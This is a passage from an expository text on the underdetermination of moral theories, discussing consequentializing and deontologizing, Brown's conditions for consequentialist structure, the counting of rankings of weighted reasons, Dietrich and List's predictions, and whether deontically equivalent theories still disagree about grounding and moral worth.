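In the fullest version of the recipe, we first take the verdicts of the theory we want to copy, then rank outcomes so that the outcome of every permissible act comes above the outcome of every impermissible alternative. On the new theory, an act is right because no available outcome ranks higher than its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* calls this the "Footian Procedure", after the philosopher Philippa Foot.

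For this to work, "outcome" has to cover more than an act's effects. A woman who tells a lie brings about a world in which she has told a lie, and this is part of the outcome even if the lie has no effects. According to Baumann's chapter *Going Algorithmic*, Andrew Oldenquist had earlier tried to treat lying as an effect of speaking, and speaking as an effect of still earlier events. Dreier more simply calls the fact that I have lied a constitutive consequence of my lying, as opposed to a causal one.

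A constraint against killing shows why a broad notion of outcomes isn't enough. Suppose that unless Mara kills one innocent person, Tom will kill two. In a second case, unless Tom kills one, Mara will kill two. The theory we are trying to copy forbids Mara to kill in the first case and Tom to kill in the second. Here are three ways to rank the outcomes, using a negative number for each killing.

| Value of a killing | Mara chooses: she kills one, against Tom kills two | Tom chooses: he kills one, against Mara kills two | Verdicts |
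|---|---|---|---|
| −1, whoever does it | −1 against −2 | −1 against −2 | Both must kill |
| −3 if Mara does it, −1 if Tom does | −3 against −2 | −1 against −6 | Mara must refrain, Tom must kill |
| −3 if the chooser does it, −1 if anyone else does | −3 against −2 | −3 against −2 | Both must refrain |

Counting killings as bad in themselves doesn't match the constraint, because two killings are then worse than one. Giving extra weight to Mara's killings gets her verdict right but Tom's badly wrong. Only the last row matches the constraint, and it does so by ranking the outcomes separately for each chooser. Philosophers call this agent-relative value. For each chooser, the outcome in which he or she has not killed is better relative to that person.

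The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains "better relative to" a person in terms of what that person should prefer. Agents have a special responsibility for their own conduct, so Mara has good reason to prefer the outcome in which she hasn't killed, while a bystander should prefer the one with fewer killings. "Better relative to Mara" therefore doesn't mean better *for* Mara, who may gain nothing by refraining.

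As the table stands, Mara would have to kill one person to stop Tom from killing four, since −3 is better than −4. That fits a moderate theory, on which constraints give way when enough is at stake. To match an absolute ban, Dreier would give the chooser's own killing a lexically prior negative weight, so that no number of killings by others could outweigh it. Many deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they would do, also forbid Mara to kill one person today to keep herself from killing two tomorrow. The last row of the table requires her to do it, because −3 is better than −6. To match the deontologists' verdict, the ranking must also depend on when she chooses.

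Dreier claims that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about every act. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, makes the same claim for any plausible non-consequentialist theory, and in later work he extends the agreement to every possible world. Each theory gets its own counterpart, as Mara and Tom's theory did, and neither philosopher claims that a single consequentialist theory could match all the others. S. A. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, thinks the more important question is whether we should consequentialize a theory, assuming that we can, but to establish deontic equivalence we only need to know that we can.

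### Which theories resist?

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that we can't always do it. He treats a choice as an agent $i$ facing a finite set $A$ of possible worlds, each the outcome of one available act, and writes $R_i(A)$ for the permissible ones. A theory counts as consequentialist if exactly one complete and transitive ranking of all worlds has the permissible options at the top in every choice. The definition ignores why acts are right, because Brown wants to make things as easy as possible for the consequentializer. He shows that a theory is consequentialist in this sense if and only if it meets three conditions:

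- **Agent Neutrality:** $R_i(A) = R_j(A)$. Any two agents with the same options have the same permissible options.
- **No Moral Dilemmas:** $R_i(A)$ is never empty.
- **Dominance:** If $x$ is permissible and $y$ is wrong in one choice that includes both, then $y$ is wrong for the same agent in every choice that includes $x$.

Any theory with a single ranking meets these conditions. To prove the converse, Brown ranks world $y$ at least as high as world $x$ if $y$ is permissible when only $x$ and $y$ are available. Since there are no dilemmas, at least one world in each pair is permissible, so the ranking covers every pair. Agent Neutrality makes the ranking the same for everyone.

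The hard part is showing that the ranking is transitive. Suppose $y$ ranks at least as high as $x$, and $z$ at least as high as $y$, but $z$ does not rank at least as high as $x$. Then $z$ is wrong and $x$ is permissible when only those two are available, and by Dominance $z$ is also wrong when all three are. If $y$ were permissible among the three, Dominance would make $z$ wrong in every choice that includes $y$. But $z$ is permissible when $y$ is the only alternative, so $y$ must be wrong among the three. By the same reasoning, $x$ must be wrong too. No option is then permissible, which contradicts No Moral Dilemmas. By a similar argument, the permissible options in larger choices are the top-ranked ones.

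Each condition rules out some familiar theories. The constraint against killing violates Agent Neutrality because, given a choice between a world in which only Mara kills and a world in which only Tom kills, Mara must choose the second and Tom must choose the first. A theory with several absolute prohibitions violates No Moral Dilemmas if an agent can face a situation where every option breaks one of them.

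Brown's clearest example of a theory that breaks Dominance permits any option with at least 80 per cent of the welfare of the best one available. If the options have welfare totals of 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96 and the option with 80 is wrong. If we replace the 120 with a 60, the threshold falls to 80 and the same option becomes permissible, although the option with 100 is available in both cases. Sen's polite guest also breaks Dominance if we describe outcomes by the slice alone, which fits Dietrich and List's finding that politeness has no consequentialist structure unless we redescribe the options.

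Brown considers the reply that value can be relative to the agent. We would then rank pairs, each consisting of a world and a person. The verdicts determine how Mara's possible outcomes rank for Mara and how Tom's rank for Tom, but no verdict depends on how an outcome for Mara compares with one for Tom. So if one ranking of these pairs fits the verdicts, many others do too, and none of them is *the* good that everyone ought to maximize.

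This point about the word "the" is fair, and is itself a small case of underdetermination. It does little harm to the search for equivalent theories, because the last row of the table gives the same verdicts as the constraint whether or not we call it a ranking of the good. Brown also concedes that Agent Neutrality has force only because his model lets any agent choose between any worlds, including those nobody could be in a position to choose. If we allowed only realistic choices, Mara's options and Tom's might never overlap, and the condition would exclude nothing.

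Dilemmas are a harder problem because a complete ranking of finitely many options always has something at the top. We could leave some outcomes unranked against each other, so that nothing is at least as good as everything else. Brown replies that an option is still one of the best if no other is better, and consequentialists must permit the best. Dreier accepts that he can't reproduce dilemmas and argues that theories containing them are implausible. His claim therefore depends heavily on the word "plausible", and someone who believes in moral dilemmas has no reason to accept it.

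The dispute over Dominance is partly about what to call consequentialism. Suppose you can take your last aspirin for a severe headache or give it to a stranger with a mild one. Common sense permits both. The philosopher Theodore Sider's "self-other utilitarianism" captures this with two rankings, one of everyone's welfare and one of everyone's except the agent's. Taking the aspirin is best on the first ranking and giving it away is best on the second. An act is permissible if no alternative beats it on both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this theory as consequentialist, but Brown shows that it violates Dominance, so it isn't consequentialist by his definition.

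Others question whether constraints require agent-relative value. In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard argues against Brown and Portmore that a consequentialist can combine agent-neutral value with constraints on what each agent may do. In *Agent-neutral deontology*, Dougherty (2011) argues that deontology has agent-neutral versions, and that deontologists and consequentialists need not disagree about any verdict.

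### Deontologizing

If consequentialists can copy their opponents' verdicts, perhaps the opponents can also copy theirs. Paul Hurley proposed this in 2013 and called it "deontologizing". He takes a consequentialist's ranking of outcomes and turns it into a ranking of acts. If the outcome of telling the truth ranks above the outcome of lying, then on the new theory telling the truth is itself the better act, and that is why we should do it.

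Many deontologists think of morality as a set of duties, so they would not recognise a ranking of acts as their kind of theory. Benjamin Sachs suggests a list of commandments, one for each of the consequentialist's verdicts. This list gives the same verdicts but, as *Going Algorithmic* points out, it is barely recognisable as a moral theory. Principles have to cover more than one situation, and they should reveal some connection between the verdicts.

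Baumann looks for something better in the history of deontology. One candidate is the doctrine of double effect, which can permit causing a harm that we foresee but do not intend. A deontologist could use it to keep a general ban on killing and still permit an act that saves five people and kills one as a side effect. But utilitarianism also requires some killings in which the death is the means of saving others, as when a surgeon could kill one patient and use the organs to save five. The doctrine supports the ban in these cases.

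W. D. Ross's "prima facie duties", which other duties can outweigh, look more promising. We could accept a general duty to keep promises and add that a duty to help others outweighs it whenever utilitarianism requires us to break one. But utilitarianism also permits us to break a promise when keeping it and breaking it would produce equal welfare. If the duty to keep promises had any fixed weight of its own, we would have to keep the promise in that case. The duty's weight would have to vary from case to case to match the totals of welfare, and then it is hard to see what the duty contributes.

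The remaining method works directly on the fundamental principle, without such general duties. Portmore calls it "Kantianizing". A Kantian holds that acts are right because they treat humanity as an end in itself. To copy utilitarianism, she only needs to add that we treat humanity as an end exactly when we give everyone's interests equal consideration in maximizing total utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy generalizes this to any two theories, one holding that acts are right because they have some feature F and the other because they have some feature G. A defender of F can copy the other theory by claiming that an act has F if and only if it has G. The theologian William Paley, for example, held that God wills us to maximize happiness, which gives utilitarianism's verdicts a religious explanation.

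The claim linking F and G still has to be possible. *Going Algorithmic* gives the example of a theory that says acts are right because they benefit God's chosen people, and specifies who those people are. This theory can't match utilitarianism, which will sometimes require one of the chosen to suffer for the greater benefit of others. So the method works only for principles vague enough to allow the other theory's verdicts. "Treat humanity as an end" may not be that vague. A Kantian who uses it to copy utilitarianism must hold that killing the one patient for his organs treats him as an end, and many Kantians would take that as proof of a mistake.

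### How strong the cases are and how far they reach

None of these philosophers set out to find underdetermination. Parfit thought he was ending a disagreement, and some consequentializers concluded that we are all consequentialists now. Baumann argues that we should read all three projects as cases of underdetermination, in the introduction to *Underdetermination in Normative Ethics*, the second part of the book *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*. This reading assumes that theories can give the same verdicts but different explanations of what makes acts right, which Dreier denies.

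*The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, a later chapter of the book, compares the projects to two strategies from the philosophy of science. Parfit's resembles the patient collection of real examples. Consequentializing and deontologizing resemble algorithms that turn any scientific theory into an equivalent rival. André Kukla's algorithm, for example, produces a rival on which the original theory holds whenever someone is observing, but the universe obeys different laws when nobody is. Kukla concedes that the results are bizarre. Baumann thinks consequentializing and deontologizing are less bizarre, because agent-relative value and a broad notion of outcomes were already respectable ideas. He still takes seriously the charge that the two methods are gimmicks.

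If consequentializing works for every plausible non-consequentialist theory and deontologizing works for every plausible consequentialist one, then every plausible moral theory has an equivalent rival. Parfit's argument, if it succeeds, shows only that some do. But *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* argues that a single example matters more in ethics than in science. A biological theory covers only part of nature, so we could accept that it has an equivalent rival and still be confident about the rest of science. A moral theory usually covers all of morality, or close to it, so if the correct one has an equivalent rival, all of morality is affected.

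In *Parfit and the Case Study of Case Studies*, Baumann (2025) calls Parfit's argument arguably the most in-depth case study of moral underdetermination to date. The argument would be the most impressive of the three cases if it worked, because Parfit did not design any of his theories to copy another. But it needs the premise about the lone swimmer's reasons and very similar premises about everyone else's. Consequentializing has the strongest claim to equivalence. We can check that Mara and Tom's agent-relative ranking yields the same verdicts as the constraint, and Brown's proof shows where a single ranking fails. For deontologizing, equivalence is certain only for the list of commandments, which is hardly a theory. The more attractive versions are still sketches.

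Rival theories within a single tradition may also be equivalent. One consequentialist may value equality for its own sake, while another values only total goodness but thinks that benefits to already well-off people add very little to it. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* suggests that the two could agree about how to distribute things in the actual world. To be deontically equivalent, they would have to agree about every possible distribution.

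More examples like Parfit's would help, especially for theories he left out, such as virtue ethics and act consequentialism. Baumann's most promising candidate is David Cummiskey's "Kantian consequentialism". Cummiskey starts from Kant's idea of the value of persons and argues that it leads to consequentialist principles. If someone could derive the same principles from an act-consequentialist foundation, we would have a second pair of equivalent theories that were not made equivalent by copying verdicts from one to the other. So far nobody has done this.

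## How does the choice of reasons change the verdict on a new case?

The woman who stayed with the child on the wall and misled the violent man now faces two more choices. In the first, she has promised to ring a friend at noon and tell him honestly what his doctor said, but just then she sees another child about to fall. Running to the child would prevent an injury (H), while making the call would keep a promise (P) and tell a truth (T). In the second, she has promised to listen to a neighbour's choir practice but would rather stay at home. Nobody will be hurt either way and nobody will ask her anything, so going has only P and staying at home has none of the three.

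Structures A, B and C all fitted the two earlier verdicts. They don't all give the same verdicts here.

| New case | A (H 3, P 1, T 1) | B (H 3, P 2, T 2) | C (only H matters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child (H) or the phone call (P and T) | 3 against 2: the child | 3 against 4: the call | 3 against 0: the child |
| The choir practice (P) or staying at home (none) | 1 against 0: go | 2 against 0: go | 0 against 0: either |

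Under C, the woman may stay at home because her promise gives her no reason to go. Under A, the promise gives her a weak reason to go, so she ought to go when she has no reason not to.

The two cases are enough to tell the three structures apart. If the woman must make the call, only B is consistent with that verdict. If she must help the child, A and C are both consistent with it, and a verdict about the choir practice distinguishes between them.

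Few cases would distinguish A from B. The two give the same verdict on 27 of the 28 possible choices between two different combinations of the three properties, and differ only on H alone against P and T together. Of the 247 possible menus with two or more different combinations, they differ on eight, the ones that include both H alone and P with T but nothing better. Someone who picked new cases at random could collect many verdicts without finding out which of the two was right.

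### Counting the rankings

Suppose that all three properties count in favour of an option, that their weights add, and that no two sets of properties tie. There are then 12 possible rankings of the eight sets, because there are six ways to order the properties by weight, and in each order the heaviest property either outweighs the other two combined or is outweighed by them.

The two original verdicts make H the heaviest property, which leaves four rankings.

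| Example weights | Ranking, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| H 4, P 2, T 1 | none, T, P, PT, H, HT, HP, HPT |
| H 4, P 1, T 2 | none, P, T, PT, H, HP, HT, HPT |
| H 4, P 3, T 2 | none, T, P, H, PT, HT, HP, HPT |
| H 4, P 2, T 3 | none, P, T, H, PT, HP, HT, HPT |

This table omits A and B because P and T tie in both. A lies on the border between the two rankings that favour the child over the phone call, and B lies on the border between the two that favour the call.

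Two more verdicts narrow the rankings to one. One is the verdict on the child and the phone call. The other has to compare P alone with T alone, as when the woman can either keep a secret she promised to keep or answer a question truthfully. If she should help the child and keep the secret, only the ranking in the top row remains, and it settles all 28 choices.

The weights are still undetermined, however. With P at 2 and T at 1, H could weigh 4, 10 or 1,000 and the ranking would be the same. The weights 4, 2 and 1 can't be rescaled into 10, 2 and 1, but both give the same verdict on every choice between sets of these three properties.

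The difference can matter once we go beyond those choices. Suppose we add a fourth property, repaying a debt, which weighs 3. Repaying a debt and keeping a promise then weigh 5 together, which is more than an injury that weighs 4 but less than one that weighs 10. Risk has a similar effect. If the woman has only a 30 per cent chance of reaching the child in time, and we discount the weight of preventing the injury to match, 10 becomes 3 and 4 becomes 1.2. Only the first outweighs a promise that weighs 2. So anyone who fits weights to verdicts, by hand or by training a machine, may have picked one of several sets of weights that agree on the old cases but give different verdicts on new ones.

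### Why the count is not a probability

The four remaining rankings split evenly between the child and the phone call. That split depends on what we assumed before counting, so it doesn't show that each verdict has a 50 per cent chance of being right.

| Assumption (no ties in any row) | Possible rankings | Fit the two original verdicts | Of these, favour the child over the call |
|---|---|---|---|
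| Any ranking of the eight sets | 40,320 | 13,440 | 10,080 |
| Weights add and may be positive or negative | 96 | 32 | 30 |
| Weights add and are all positive | 12 | 4 | 2 |

The evidence is the same in every row, but the share of rankings that favour the child is 75 per cent in the first, 94 per cent in the second and 50 per cent in the third. The second figure is so high because a ranking can favour the call only if promises and truths both count for it. We can't treat any of these shares as a probability unless we have some reason to think that the rankings in that row are equally likely.

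The table also shows that most of the predictive power comes from additivity, the assumption that reasons add up, which the two verdicts do nothing to establish. If the weighing relation can be any ranking, knowing that H outweighs P and that H outweighs T doesn't settle whether H outweighs P and T together.

### More than three properties

The number of rankings grows very fast. Mathematicians have counted them while studying how people rank events by probability, where the probabilities of separate outcomes add just as the weights do here. *Number of comparative probability orderings on all subsets of n elements*, in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), gives the counts for a fixed order of the single elements. Multiplying these counts by the number of possible orders gives the totals below.

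| Properties | Count with the order of single properties fixed | All rankings | Verdicts needed in the worst case, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 14 | 336 | 9 |
| 5 | 516 | 61,920 | 16 |
| 6 | 124,187 | 89,414,640 | 27 |

Fine and Gill's *The Enumeration of Comparative Probability Relations* (1976) gives computer counts of these relations for sets of up to six elements. For larger sets, it gives bounds on their number, with an exponent that increases with the square of the number of elements.

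The numbers in the last column are more manageable. A verdict that one of two options is right can at best halve the number of candidates, so we need at least 16 verdicts, and possibly more, to be sure of identifying the right ranking of five properties among 61,920 candidates.

With luck, we need far fewer. In the example, the verdict for the child over the call made the two original verdicts redundant, since anything that outweighs P and T together also outweighs each alone. Given that all three properties count in favour, two verdicts were enough to fix the whole ranking. Christian, Conder and Slinko prove in *Flippable Pairs and Subset Comparisons in Comparative Probability Orderings* that $n-1$ comparisons is the minimum for any additive ranking of $n$ properties, and that many rankings achieve it. But we have to know which comparisons to make, and that depends on the ranking we are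 trying to find.

From five properties on, there is a further complication. A ranking can be atomistic, so that adding the same property to both sides never changes the result, and still not correspond to any set of weights. Christian and colleagues give an example due to Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg. Number the properties 1 to 5, and suppose that:

- 4 outweighs 1 and 3 together;
- 2 and 3 outweigh 1 and 4;
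- 1 and 5 outweigh 3 and 4;
- 1, 3 and 4 outweigh 2 and 5.

Across the four winning sides, properties 1, 3 and 4 appear twice each, and 2 and 5 appear once each. The counts are the same for the losing sides, so the two totals would be equal under any weights. But every winning side is supposed to be heavier, so no weights fit all four verdicts. A person could still hold these verdicts, and apply them consistently, without having in mind any numbers that would explain them.

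### What a prediction has to assume

So far, we have assumed that what mattered in the old cases matters in the new one, and in the same way. Either assumption can fail. Many people think that a promise extracted by threats gives no reason to keep it. For them, P matters when the woman has promised to go to choir practice but not when someone has frightened her into promising. Or a person might reason as in A in daily life but give telling the truth a weight of 4 under oath. If a witness could either give the evidence she promised or save a child outside the courthouse, A implies that she should save the child, by 3 to 2, but this person would say that she should testify, by 5 to 3. We couldn't have learned this from the verdicts about the first child and the violent man, because neither case involved an oath. Some philosophers think that the weight of a reason often changes with the context.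 If they are right, the second assumption often fails.

In their 2016 paper on individual choice, Dietrich and List show precisely how far predictions can extend under different versions of these assumptions. They start from a weakness in classical choice theory. The theory explains choices by a ranking of whole options, so it can predict choices only in contexts that recur or on new menus made up of options already ranked. But a new option may have familiar properties, and the reasons structure that explained the old choices may apply to those properties.

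Their method has three steps:

1. Find a reasons structure that fits the choices observed so far.
2. Extend its relevance function to new contexts, keeping the weighing relation the same.
3. Predict the options that the extended structure selects.

The same method works for verdicts. In step 2, the weighing carries over by stipulation. What matters in a new context is also partly constrained, because anyone who says that promises matter in one context but not another has to point to a difference in context properties, such as the threat.

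Dietrich and List describe three kinds of prediction, which make increasingly strong assumptions.

| Prediction | What the new context must share with observed ones | Accurate if |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | The same profiles on offer as in some observed context, counting all admissible properties | The person's choices in all contexts have some reasons structure |
| Semi-courageous | The same context properties as some observed context, and the same sets of relevant properties on offer as in some observed context | The structure fitted to the observed choices extends to all contexts |
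| Courageous | As above, but only those context properties that affect which properties are relevant have to match | The structure extends to all contexts, and no further context properties affect what is relevant |

Cautious predictions are the same whether we accept A, B or C. If another woman has to choose between another child and another appointment, the profiles are again H alone and P alone, and all three structures imply that she must stay. Underdetermination causes no problem for these predictions, because they only apply old verdicts to cases with the same properties.

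Semi-courageous predictions depend on which properties we think are relevant. Under C, the phone call has no relevant properties, so the woman is choosing between H and nothing, which is also how C represented her choice between the child on the wall and the appointment. C therefore gives a semi-courageous prediction that she must help the child. Under A and B, she is choosing between H and the combination of P and T, which neither of the original cases offered. A and B therefore give neither a semi-courageous nor a courageous prediction, since both kinds need the same match between relevant properties.

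The results of 3 against 2 and 4 against 3 in the first table require a bolder rule, which Dietrich and List mention only in a footnote. This rule gives a prediction whenever the weighing relation ranks one of the available sets at least as high as every other, even if nobody has faced that combination of sets before. The relation must then already rank sets that no observed choice has compared, and additive weights are one way to make it do so. The disagreement between A and B over the phone call concerns only comparisons of this kind.

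C, which includes the fewest reasons, makes predictions where A and B make none, because the fewer properties we treat as relevant, the more new cases look like old ones. C is also the most open to error of the three, since its prediction depends on the claim that promises and truths never matter.

Even two structures that agree about every possible case can differ in this way, as the relativist and universalist explanations of Chocoholic Coco's choices do. Suppose we have only seen him choose between medium and small fruit when there was no chocolate, and the next basket has a big fruit and a small one, again without chocolate. On the relativist explanation, size doesn't matter to Coco here, so all the fruit looks alike to him, as it did before, and we can make a semi-courageous prediction that he will pick at random. On the universalist explanation, size always matters, so a big fruit beside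 a small one is a new combination and we can't make a semi-courageous prediction, although the explanation's whole ranking implies the same choices.

Our trust in any of these predictions should depend on the cases we have observed. Dietrich and List point out that the fewer contexts we have observed, the easier it is to find a structure that fits them, and the less we learn about other contexts from that fit. A large random sample would be better evidence, but even a large sample can leave out a whole kind of situation. If it contains no choices involving luxury goods, it can't show that the presence of luxury goods changes what someone cares about. Likewise, a large collection of moral verdicts can't show that an oath changes which reasons matter if none of the cases involve oaths.

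Dietrich and List also argue that an explanation which fits a person's choices by coincidence is likely to fail in new contexts, so getting the psychology right helps with prediction. In Schwarz's example of the coffee drinker, an explanation based on red cups fails once someone changes the cups. In ethics, however, we might want to predict either what a person will judge in a new case or which verdict is correct. To predict the person's judgment, we need the reasons that actually move them. A perfect model of someone who reasons as in B would let us predict that they will tell the woman to make the call, but it wouldn't show that she should make it.

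### One death or billions of small harms

Moral theories that agree about more familiar cases can disagree about whether to prevent one death or spare a huge number of people a small harm. Dietrich and List use a Temkin-style case of this kind, taken from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. The options are to cure one person, help 10,000 people or help billions, with welfare totals of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 respectively.

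Here are the verdicts of three theories. The first is based only on total welfare. The second, Dietrich and List's own structure, adds the property of disrespect. The third ranks the options in a circle.

| Available options | Total welfare | Welfare and disrespect | Circular ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one or the 10,000 | The 10,000 | The 10,000 | The 10,000 |
| The 10,000 or the billions | The billions | The billions | The billions |
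| The one or the billions | The billions | The one | The one |
| All three | The billions | The 10,000 | Nothing is permissible |

All three theories give the same verdicts on the first two choices. On the third, total welfare disagrees with the other two, and many people find its verdict counterintuitive. A defender of total welfare can reply that we are bad at imagining billions of people, and that our verdicts on the first two choices, which both followed the totals, are more trustworthy. The other two theories agree about every pair of options and disagree only when all three are available.

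Even if we accept all four verdicts in the disrespect column, some new cases remain undecided. Dietrich and List call an option disrespectful if someone loses a "very significantly greater" amount of welfare under it than anyone would lose under some available alternative. They do not say how much greater the loss must be, and the four verdicts do not settle it. Suppose that the billions are three billion people and that everyone within a group gains equally. Curing the one is then worth 5,000 to that person, avoiding a considerable impairment is worth 1 to each of the 10,000, and avoiding a very slight one is worth five millionths to each of the billions. The one stands to lose 5,000 times as much as each of the 10,000 and a billion times as much as each of the billions, while each of the 10,000 stands to lose 200,000 times as much as each of the billions. If we measure disrespect by these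 ratios, any cutoff between 200,000 and a billion gives the four verdicts.

Now suppose that we can either cure the one or spare 20 million people an impairment that would lower each person's welfare by a thousandth of a unit. Sparing the 20 million would save 20,000 units in total, four times as much as the cure, but the one stands to lose five million times as much as any of them. If the cutoff is a million, helping the 20 million would be disrespectful, and we must cure the one. If the cutoff is 100 million, it would not be disrespectful, and we must help the 20 million and let the one die.

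## If two theories agree on every verdict, what do they still disagree about?

Two people who agree about every possible choice may still explain their verdicts differently. In the earlier example, one thinks the woman should stay because of the child, and the other because God allows nothing else. Their advice will never conflict, and philosophers disagree about whether the two still have anything to argue about.

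Dreier thinks that such theories don't disagree at all. According to what he calls the Extensionality Thesis, nothing matters in a moral view except its verdicts. Portmore replies that a moral theory also says what makes acts right, so two theories can give all the same verdicts and still be different theories. Dietrich and List side with Portmore and compare the dispute to one about science. Instrumentalists think that the main point of a scientific theory is to fit the observations, so they think the choice between theories that fit the same observations matters little. Realists think that at most one of those theories is true. Dietrich and List think that anyone who considers moral reasons important should reject Dreier's view, which resembles instrumentalism.

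### Dreier's case

Dreier's best example is equality. Suppose one person holds, as John Rawls did, that equality doesn't make an outcome good but does help make the act that produces it right. Another holds that equality makes outcomes good and therefore helps make the acts that produce them right. Dreier thinks they would soon realise they didn't disagree, since both think equality helps make acts right and they differ only in whether they call it "good".

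Dreier extends this to all moral theories with an idea from Philippa Foot, who suggested that we have no notion of a good state of affairs until we get one from certain moral theories. Dreier claims only that any notion we do have has too little content to be separated from the notion of what we are to choose. If "the best outcome" means little more than "the outcome to choose", then a theory on which we should bring about the best outcome adds nothing to its verdicts. A deontologist and her consequentialist counterpart are then like two people who say that water boils at 212 degrees Fahrenheit and at 100 degrees Celsius.

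Some consequentializers concluded that we are all consequentialists. Brown compares this to hiring someone to paint your red house blue and finding that he has built a blue replica next door. Your house is still red, just as the deontologist's theory is unchanged. The objection doesn't apply to Dreier, who accepts that every theory can be deontologized too. If the difference is only one of notation, we can all be both consequentialists and deontologists.

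Baumann thinks this argument is closer to Quine's view than to the instrumentalists'. In *Skeptical Repercussions*, he describes Quine's example of a physics textbook with the words "electron" and "molecule" swapped throughout. Many sentences in the new book contradict the old one, but nobody would think the two disagree about the world. Quine proposed treating every conflict between empirically equivalent theories this way. Baumann replies that this is plausible for "electron" because we understand electrons only through the theory, but we understand "good outcome" independently of any moral theory.

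This reply works better for some outcomes than for others. We can see without a theory that a flood that drowns nobody has a better outcome than one that drowns a village. It's much less clear that, before the theory, we had any idea of an outcome being "better relative to Mara" because Tom did the killing.

### What Schroeder says against it

In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Schroeder grants Dreier the example of equality but denies that it generalizes, because some theorists have a good reason to call one thing good and not another. His example is a theory Nozick describes, on which we should maximize the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human being to benefit others. Happiness comes in degrees, and we can trade one creature's gain against another's loss, whereas the constraint only divides acts into the permitted and the forbidden. Someone who calls only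 happiness "good" is therefore marking a real division within her theory, on which choosing the better outcome is sometimes wrong.

Frances Kamm holds that we may not kill one person to save others because persons are inviolable. A consequentialist can copy her verdicts by treating each violation as a very bad outcome. But nothing we do can make a person more or less inviolable, so inviolability is not an outcome we could promote.

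Dreier could also consequentialize the explanation and say that the killing is wrong because its bad consequences include having violated a person. *Going Algorithmic* concedes that this is logically possible, but Kamm would then be agreeing with a claim she set out to deny. Baumann doesn't claim to have refuted Dreier here, but he notes that most people find the Extensionality Thesis hard to believe. Dreier himself calls his grounds for it a "suspicion" and a "hunch".

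If Dreier is right, he also undermines the best-known argument for consequentializing. Portmore recommends it because it combines the plausible verdicts of other theories with the attractive idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome. Schroeder points out that one theory can't be more attractive than another unless the two are different. And if "best" just means "to be chosen", the attractive idea is a tautology. Portmore's argument therefore works only if Dreier is wrong and non-consequentialists agree that they would lose nothing equally attractive by consequentializing. A contractualist may well disagree, finding it more compelling to base morality on what people could agree to.

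Deontologizing makes the notational view harder to accept. Consider an ordinary utilitarian and a Kantian who has copied all of the utilitarian's verdicts. Neither uses "consequence" in an unusual sense, and the Kantian still gives the standard Kantian explanation of why acts are right. *Going Algorithmic* observes that the two traditions have often defined themselves in opposition to each other, which nobody does with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

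### Grounding

There is a better argument on Dreier's side. Write $Fx$ for "$x$ treats humanity as an end" and $Gx$ for "$x$ has the highest-ranked outcome". If the Kantian theory and its consequentialist counterpart are deontically equivalent, and each makes its own feature necessary and sufficient for rightness, then

$$\Box\,\forall x\,(Fx \leftrightarrow Gx),$$

which means that in every possible case, exactly the same acts have the two features. This would be a remarkable coincidence if the features were distinct. The natural explanation is that "treats humanity as an end" and "has the highest-ranked outcome" are two descriptions of one feature, and then the theories agree about what makes acts right after all.

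Baumann answers with the idea of grounding, the relation between two facts when one holds because of the other. This "because" is not causal, since cruelty doesn't bring about an act's wrongness a moment later, as a spark brings about a fire. Grounding also has a direction. If utilitarianism is true, an act is required if and only if it maximizes welfare, and that statement stays true if we swap the two conditions. But the act is required because it maximizes welfare, not the other way around.

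In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Both answers are compatible with the gods loving all the pious acts and no others, so a complete list of what the gods love would not settle the question. Similarly, we can't tell from the formula above whether acts are right because they have $F$ or because they have $G$.

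This shows that two theories can agree on every verdict and differ in their explanations, but not that any given pair does. Having three sides and having three angles look like different features of a triangle, although no figure could have one without the other. But the polite guest's two possible reasons, that a slice is polite and that it is not the biggest on offer, look like the same reason worded in two ways, and Dreier's view fits that pair well.

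Two "because" claims may also be compatible, since one reason can rest on another, as the rain did on staying dry. Someone who says that God allows nothing else because the child would be hurt agrees that the injury is the fundamental reason. The two people at the start disagree only if one of them thinks that God's permission makes acts right or wrong and that the injury by itself does not.

### The honest shopkeeper

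If equivalent theories do differ about reasons, we might expect the difference to appear outside their verdicts, perhaps in moral worth, the credit a person deserves for doing the right thing. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even a child, because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does what he ought to do, but Kant thinks his act has no moral worth because he acts from self-interest, not duty.

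Julia Markovits (2010) proposes a different condition in *Acting for the Right Reasons*. She holds that an act has moral worth when the agent's reasons for doing it are the reasons that justify it. Nomy Arpaly (2003), in *Unprincipled Virtue*, defends a similar view using Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes it is wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit if he is responding to Jim's humanity, because that is what makes helping him right.

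Now imagine two more shopkeepers who charge fair prices. One does so because he cares about his customers' welfare, and has never thought about respect. The other does so because he thinks cheating people would be using them, and gives no thought to their welfare. Under Markovits's condition, the first deserves credit if welfare makes honest dealing right, and the second does if respect makes it right. A utilitarian and a Kantian who agree about every act would therefore disagree about which man deserves credit. They would disagree even though the right-making features always occur together, because a person can be moved by the thought of one without thinking of the other.

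This disagreement may disappear on Kant's condition. If credit goes to people who do what is right because it is right, two theories that agree on which acts are right will credit the same people. So equivalent theories differ about moral worth only if we add an account of it like Arpaly's or Markovits's, and the verdicts don't determine which account to add.

We could also suspect that "he deserves credit" is really a verdict about how to act. Praising someone is an act, and the theories agree about every act. If deserving credit meant only that we ought to praise the man, the utilitarian and the Kantian would have to agree about whether he deserves it. So their disagreement must be about whether he merits esteem, regardless of what anyone ought to do. Someone who thinks no question remains once we know whom to praise, reward and trust will side with Dreier.

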